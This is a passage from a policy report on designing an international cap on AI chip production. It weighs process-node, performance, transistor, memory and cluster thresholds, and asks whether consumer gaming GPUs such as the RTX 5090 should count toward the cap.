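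Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip with stacked logic in 2030. A stacked chip would fit more transistors into the same area without a finer process, so a cap defined by process node would apply equally to it and to unstacked chips made on the same process.

Regulators could control bonding machines as well as lithography machines. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists hybrid-bonding equipment and machines for making HBM among the things an international agreement should track. That would cover stacked chips at any node, though manufacturers of ordinary memory and camera sensors use similar bonding techniques.

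### Why node names make poor legal definitions

Manufacturers choose the names of their processes and can change them. In 2021 Intel renamed an improved version of its 10-nanometre process "Intel 7". The "12-nanometre" process used to make the V100 is a refinement of TSMC's 16-nanometre one. If an agreement capped chips made "at 7 nanometres or finer", a company could avoid the cap by naming its next process "8-nanometre".

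The classification of SMIC's N+3 process, which is used to make the Ascend 950, would immediately be disputed. Epoch AI calls it a 7-nanometre node in one place and elsewhere groups it with processes equivalent to 5 to 7 nanometres. Its density of 113 million transistors per square millimetre is between common estimates for TSMC's original 7-nanometre process (about 90 million) and its 5-nanometre process (about 140 million). A threshold of 5 nanometres would include or exclude most of China's AI chips depending on whose classification was used.

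The US rule relies partly on physical structure instead. It covers any processor with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface as fins or similar shapes. An inspector can see these under an electron microscope, whatever the manufacturer calls the process. For flat transistors, the rule still depends on a node, which it defines using a figure in a 2016 industry roadmap.

A more precise definition can also go wrong, as it did for memory. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted support for factories making memory at "18 nm half-pitch" or finer. In December 2024 it replaced that phrase with numbers from the industry roadmap, including a cell area below 0.0019 square micrometres. The roadmap described a theoretical model, and the 18-nanometre memory that factories actually made had larger cells, so the new definition missed some of the factories it was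 meant to cover. A month later the agency raised the cell area limit to 0.0026 square micrometres, lowered the density limit, and added a test based on the number of vertical connections through each die.

An international agreement would be slower to amend, so its negotiators would do better to specify properties an inspector can measure, such as transistor density and structure, and to test the wording on real products before signing.

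### Lines based on performance, transistors and memory

The rules already contain several measures that could replace or supplement the process node. Performance density is TPP divided by die area. The table lists these measures for five chips.

| Chip | Process | TPP | Performance density | Transistors | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 5 nm family | 15,824 | 19 | 80 billion | Yes |
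| Huawei Ascend 950PR | SMIC, 7 nm class | about 8,000 | 10 | up to 90 billion | Probably not |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 5 nm family | 6,700 | 8.9 | 92 billion | No |
| Groq's first processor | 14 nm | 6,000 | 8.3 | 27 billion | No |
| Nvidia V100 | 12 nm | 2,000 | 2.5 | 21 billion | Yes |

A limit on performance per chip, such as the US threshold of 4,800 TPP, would cover Groq's 14-nanometre processor, which a 7-nanometre cutoff would miss, but not the V100. Its main weakness is that buyers can use more chips that fall just below the limit, as Chinese companies did with the H20. A foundry also cannot easily check a chip's performance while it is making the wafer.

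A limit on performance density indirectly separates chips by manufacturing process, because an old process can't fit much arithmetic into a square millimetre. But the US formula for density counts only the area of dies with non-planar transistors. A 28-nanometre chip with planar transistors has a counted area of zero, so its density can't be calculated and only the limit on total performance could restrict it.

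Transistor count is easier to verify. A foundry can multiply the die's area by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre, which gives an upper limit without seeing the design file. For the 950PR's two dies, the upper limit is 90 billion. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose a threshold of 30 billion after finding that chips below its earlier warning level of 50 billion could exceed the performance limit. Groq's processor exceeds that performance limit with only 27 billion. The agency also planned to raise the threshold for chips without HBM to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, which would suit ordinary electronics but would also help chips like Groq's.

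A limit on HBM, which only a few companies make, would apply regardless of the process used to make a chip. It would constrain new chips on old processes especially tightly. Supplying a million H100e with 32-gigabyte V100s would require about 250 million gigabytes of HBM, twice as much as with B300s. But the limit would miss the 950PR, Groq's processor and every gaming card. It might also be unclear whether the limit covered memory bonded directly to a processor, because the US control on HBM does not cover a package that is mainly a processor.

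### A limit on total computing capacity

All of these tests classify one chip at a time. In a letter to the US Commerce Secretary, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips" and proposed also capping China's total computing capacity at 10% of America's, counting both the chips it makes and those it imports. Under the proposal, each exported chip could be at most slightly better than the best chip China could produce at scale, judged on TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth.

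A cap on total H100e removes the incentive to make many weak chips. A million H100e counts the same whether it comes from B300s or V100s, and the V100s would cost far more to run, so manufacturers would have little reason to use old processes. They would still favour chips with high memory bandwidth, as the H20 example showed, unless the unit also counted bandwidth.

The committee's limit is set at 10% of American capacity, so it rises whenever American capacity does. A global cap would need a fixed amount instead. It would also need better information than the committee's letter contains. The committee cites a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips domestically in 2025, whereas Epoch AI estimates that it produced 800,000. Much of the difference may come from chips with smuggled or stockpiled foreign parts, which don't fit neatly into either of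 the committee's two categories.

Regulators would therefore still have to count chips at the factory, but they could use a process cutoff to decide which factories to visit. A cutoff at 14/16 nanometres seems the most sensible. It covers the V100, the TPU v3, Groq's processor and the proposed stacked designs, and it gives inspectors a physical feature to check for, non-planar transistors. Extending inspections to 28 nanometres would guard against an AI chip that nobody has yet shown to be useful for large language models. It would also add factories in several more countries, and most of those factories make parts for cars and household electronics.

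## Whether a cap should extend to consumer hardware

Inspectors who visited every factory making chips at 14/16 nanometres or finer would find processors for gaming cards and desktop computers as well as AI accelerators. Governments would then have to decide whether to count the consumer processors toward the cap.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make a short case for leaving consumer graphics cards out. They propose adding a tamper-resistant processor to AI chips that could prove to other countries how the owner was using the chip, or block forbidden uses. They think consumer cards could probably do without it, for four reasons:

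- Legal and practical obstacles keep large companies from using the cards in data centres.
- Too few cards exist for anyone to stockpile enough of them.
- Bulk buying would attract attention.
- Governments couldn't recall the cards people already own, so restricting new ones would hardly hinder a malicious buyer who needs only a few.

As a condition of the exemption, governments would still make reasonable efforts to limit the cards' usefulness in large clusters and to stop any one buyer from stockpiling them. Aarne and Petrie want to govern the most powerful models, and small amounts of outside computing don't threaten that goal. A production cap would instead limit the total amount of AI computing, so it would matter if gaming cards took over much of the world's chatbot work.

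### How the four reasons hold up under a cap

The main legal obstacle is Nvidia's driver licence. The February 2025 version restricts the gaming drivers to cards the user owns and still bars data-centre use, without the earlier exception for blockchain processing. But customers had already begun filling data centres with cheaper gaming cards when Nvidia first added the data-centre clause, according to bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres*, so the practical obstacles had evidently not stopped them. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes those obstacles as "likely manageable" with a substantial engineering effort.

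Aarne and Petrie note that large companies avoid gaming cards even though the cards are arguably more cost-effective. At list prices, however, hosting and electricity make an RTX 5090 more expensive than a B300 for training, so companies have had little reason to make the effort to switch. That would change once a cap pushed the B300's price above break-even.

Aarne and Petrie cite the IAPS study for the claim that too few cards exist, but its findings are less reassuring. In its simulations, a well-funded Chinese effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years, enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly but not to keep up with the frontier. IAPS considered its largest scenario implausible because imports on that scale would provoke tighter export controls, but a cap that exempted gaming cards would lack that safeguard.

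The claim also depends on output staying near today's level. Wafers freed by a cap could be used to make about 10 million RTX 5090s a year, or 2.1 million H100e. That is three times the estimated capacity of all gaming cards now in use that have at least 24 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia might also make the cards better at AI. IAPS notes that manufacturers normally gain from keeping consumer cards poor at large AI workloads, because companies then buy more expensive products. It adds that this incentive could reverse if consumer cards were the only ones manufacturers could sell in China. A cap would create a similar incentive worldwide.

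The evidence on whether bulk buying would attract attention is mixed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, while indictments and investigative reporting account for fewer than 300,000. If buyers could acquire that many restricted accelerators with so little trace, they could probably acquire gaming cards too, since those would be legal to buy and less closely watched. Cryptocurrency miners bought up gaming cards in 2020 and 2021 through automated retail purchases, as TechPowerUp recounts. The shortage continued even though it was widely noticed.

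Large sites are easier to notice than purchases. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, about as much as 10,000 H100s. Gaming cards use more power for the same performance, so about 11,000 RTX 5090s would draw that much while providing only 2,300 H100e. But inspectors would still have to find out what the site was for, because a warehouse of gaming cards might look much like a cryptocurrency mine. US energy officials have identified 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts.

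Governments can't recall consumer cards already sold, which is a good argument against restrictions aimed at small-scale misuse but a weak one against limiting new production. They can't easily recall old A100s either, and a cap on new accelerators would still slow the growth of the total stock.

### The case for inclusion

The best reason to include consumer hardware is that AI may come to need less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, work that takes 16 H100s today would take fewer than two after two years, and about one RTX 5090 after four. They would ban the research behind this trend, partly to avoid having to monitor consumer computers. They doubt that such monitoring could be effective and think it would be wrong to try.

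Aarne and Petrie answer this kind of argument by saying that more efficient methods also help whoever has the most computing power. In their view, the leading developers would stay ahead and could use their better models to defend against weaker ones, so governments would only need to control the frontier as it moves. The disagreement is about what makes a model dangerous. If a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, gaming cards will eventually matter, however far ahead the largest data centres are. An exemption for gaming cards could last much longer if defenders with better models can contain the weaker ones.

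Aarne and Petrie also expect that someone with a few gaming cards could not obtain a powerful model's weights, because security processors would protect the weights. This protection applies only to weights that developers keep private. Many capable models are free to download, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people can already run sophisticated models on consumer hardware. Capping new cards would do little to change this, since existing cards can run the same models.

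In *How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 review, Koopmanschap and Barten consider only AI accelerators and leave to further research whether consumer GPUs and ordinary processors could also be used to break an agreement. They expect this question to become more pressing, because falling computing requirements and training that needs less communication would make consumer GPUs more useful.

### Costs to gamers, researchers and small firms

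If gaming cards and accelerators shared one allowance measured in H100e, Nvidia would favour the product that earned more per unit of the allowance. An RTX 5090 has about 9% of the speed of a B300. If the B300's price rose to $100,000, the RTX 5090 would have to sell for about $9,300, nearly twice its recent retail price of $4,920, to bring in as much revenue per H100e. Nvidia would probably make fewer gaming cards, and gamers would pay more for them.

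Researchers and small firms would pay the higher price too. A university laboratory with eight RTX 5090s has 1.7 H100e of computing power, far too little for frontier training but enough for many small experiments. A clinic that runs a model on its own computer to keep patient records private would also pay more, which would do little to further the cap's aims.

A separate allowance for gaming cards would stop accelerators from displacing them in production, but AI companies could still outbid gamers for the cards in shops.

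### Limiting clusters instead of products

A middle course is to let anyone buy a gaming card but regulate large concentrations of them. Scher and colleagues take this approach in MIRI's draft agreement, which would require monitoring of any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more accelerator memory (1,280 gigabytes) than 16 H100s. Gaming cards could fall under this rule as repurposed hardware.

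Scher and colleagues designed the memory test to prevent illicit distributed training, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) also recommends memory and computing limits for clusters among its countermeasures.

The table applies both limits to consumer hardware, using the 16-bit speeds given earlier.

| Set of hardware | Computing capacity (limit: 16 H100e) | Memory (limit: 1,280 GB) | Result |
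|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming café with 100 RTX 5070s, 12 GB each | 6.3 H100e | 1,200 GB | Below both limits |
| The same café with RTX 5090s, 32 GB each | 21 H100e | 3,200 GB | Above both |
| Rack of 32 RTX 4090s converted to 48 GB each | 5.3 H100e | 1,536 GB | Above the memory limit |
| The same rack with ordinary 24 GB cards | 5.3 H100e | 768 GB | Below both |
| Three Mac Studios, 512 GB each | Probably under 1 H100e | 1,536 GB | Above the memory limit, if unified memory counts |
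| Ten Nvidia DGX Sparks, 128 GB each | 0.6 to 1.3 H100e | 1,280 GB | Exactly at the memory limit, if unified memory counts |

Consumer hardware usually reaches the memory limit before the speed limit. It takes 76 RTX 5090s to exceed the speed limit but only 41 to exceed the memory limit. If regulators rated the 5090 by its fastest 8-bit mode, 38 cards would exceed the speed limit.

The draft sets the threshold high enough that individuals should rarely reach it, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. The memory test covers much cheaper hardware. Three of the largest Mac Studios cost about $67,000, and the 27 converted RTX 4090s needed to exceed the limit would cost about $90,000. A film studio or a small software company could easily own either.

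The Macs would count only if "accelerator memory" includes unified memory. Seven of AMD's 192-gigabyte desktops exceed the limit if all their memory counts, but it takes nine if only the 160 gigabytes available to the graphics cores counts. Counting all unified memory would also mean monitoring an office with 41 Mac minis of 32 gigabytes each. A minimum amount of memory per machine would exclude that office but still cover the large Mac Studios.

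It is also unclear which machines count as one cluster. The draft treats chips as a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work together. The café meets the first condition because its PCs share a room, and it could meet the second because 26 ordinary gigabit connections total 26 gigabits per second. Yet the notes to the draft describe 25 gigabits per second as faster than connections outside data centres, which suggests that Scher and colleagues had a single fast link in mind. If being in one building were enough, the memory limit would be exceeded by a student residence with 81 separately owned gaming PCs, each with a 16-gigabyte card, or by a warehouse with 41 boxed RTX 5090s.

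These details matter because coverage brings heavy duties. The café would have to become a declared facility, open to inspection, and its country would have to update a register of its chips at least every 90 days. Selling an old card would require two weeks' notice and approval. A broken card would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

A better definition could count chips only if they share an operator who uses them for AI. It could exempt shop stock that is backed by sales records, and measure installed memory so that converted cards count in full. An inspector would then need some evidence of what the machines do, which is harder to check than a list of parts.

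Even a clear cluster limit would not cap production, because it would affect a company with 290,000 RTX 5090s but not the number of cards Nvidia could make. MIRI's draft also lets monitored clusters run existing models, so the company could still move chatbot work to gaming cards. To prevent this, governments would have to count the cluster toward the company's share of capped computing capacity or ban commercial AI use on it.

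Lowering the limit would extend the rules to smaller sites. Scher and colleagues suggest that a future limit might be 8 H100e. If the memory limit also fell by half, to 640 gigabytes, the rules would cover two of the largest Mac Studios or a café with 54 RTX 5070s. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a lower size limit would make tracking computing hardware harder and more intrusive.

### Sales reports and bulk-purchase limits

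Governments could start by requiring sales reports, which would place little burden on buyers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a registry in which chip manufacturers report production volumes, specifications and sales. Auditors would compare these reports with factory logs, customs documents and purchase records. The registry is meant for high-performance AI chips but could also include the largest gaming cards.

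MIRI's draft calls for reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales above 1 H100e. A single RTX 5090 is far below that level, but an order for five would exceed it, so the draft needs to specify whether the threshold applies to each chip or to each order.

Aarne and Petrie suggest asking distributors to prove that a random sample of consumer cards went to ordinary customers. If a buyer diverts n cards and officials check a share p of all sales, the chance that they check at least one diverted card is:

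chance of a check = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If officials check one sale in a thousand at random, the chance that they check at least one diverted card is 63% when 1,000 cards are diverted and over 99% when 5,000 are. Most gamers would never have to provide documents. The checks depend on officials recognising false documents, and they miss cards that gamers buy honestly and later resell.

A limit on bulk purchases would act sooner, stopping a large order before delivery. It could match the cluster limit, so nobody could buy more than 40 RTX 5090s without a licence. Universities, computer makers and gaming cafés would need a quick way to get a licence. The weakness is that sellers would have to know when several orders come from the same buyer. The miners' automated purchases suggest that ordinary online shops would struggle with this, so the limit would work best if applied to sales by manufacturers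 and large distributors.

### Built-in limits and the mining precedent

Manufacturers could also make the cards worse at AI. In 2021 Nvidia tried something similar with cryptocurrency mining, adding a limiter to the RTX 3060 and later to other gaming cards. Shacknews' *NVIDIA removes its Lite Hash Rate crypto limiter from RTX 30-series GPUs* describes the aim as discouraging miners from buying up the cards.

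The limiter failed to end the shortage. Nvidia accidentally released a driver without it, which spread among miners before the company could withdraw it, and some mining software got around the restriction. Demand fell only when cryptocurrency prices crashed and Ethereum stopped using graphics cards in September 2022, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). A month later, Nvidia released drivers that no longer applied the limit. In a test on an RTX 3080 Ti, PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* found that mining speed rose from 75 million to more than 103 million attempts per second. The limiter had still been slowing that card's mining by about a quarter, but by then mining was unprofitable even without it.

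An AI limiter would be harder to design than the mining limiter, which targeted a particular kind of calculation. AI models rely on matrix multiplication, which many games also use to sharpen images. Nvidia already halves the training speed of its gaming cards, but that does little to slow decoding, which usually depends on memory bandwidth. Reducing the bandwidth would slow games too.

A limiter that inspected each program would create other problems. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that monitoring AI workloads on chips would create at least a security weakness and at worst a government backdoor, and might drive AI use underground. Aarne and Petrie suggest a gentler incentive, a small tax on general-purpose chips or fast networking. This would favour hardware like game consoles, which make it hard to run arbitrary software.

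### Limiting the output of the largest cards

An output limit on high-end cards would directly address the risk that manufacturers use wafers freed by the cap to make gaming hardware. It could cover cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, which fewer than 3% of the PCs in Steam's November survey appear to have. Most gamers could keep buying cards with less memory, and inspectors could count the largest processors at the factory. The limit would also have to include professional cards built on those processors, or Nvidia could sell more of those instead.

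A limit near current output would prevent a large expansion without creating a new shortage for gamers. Governments would first need to know how many of these cards Nvidia makes, which the company doesn't publish. A cap could therefore exempt consumer hardware at first, require sales reports for the largest cards, and limit their output only if production rose well above its earlier level. The agreement would have to specify the threshold in advance, because manufacturers could otherwise sell millions of cards while governments negotiated.
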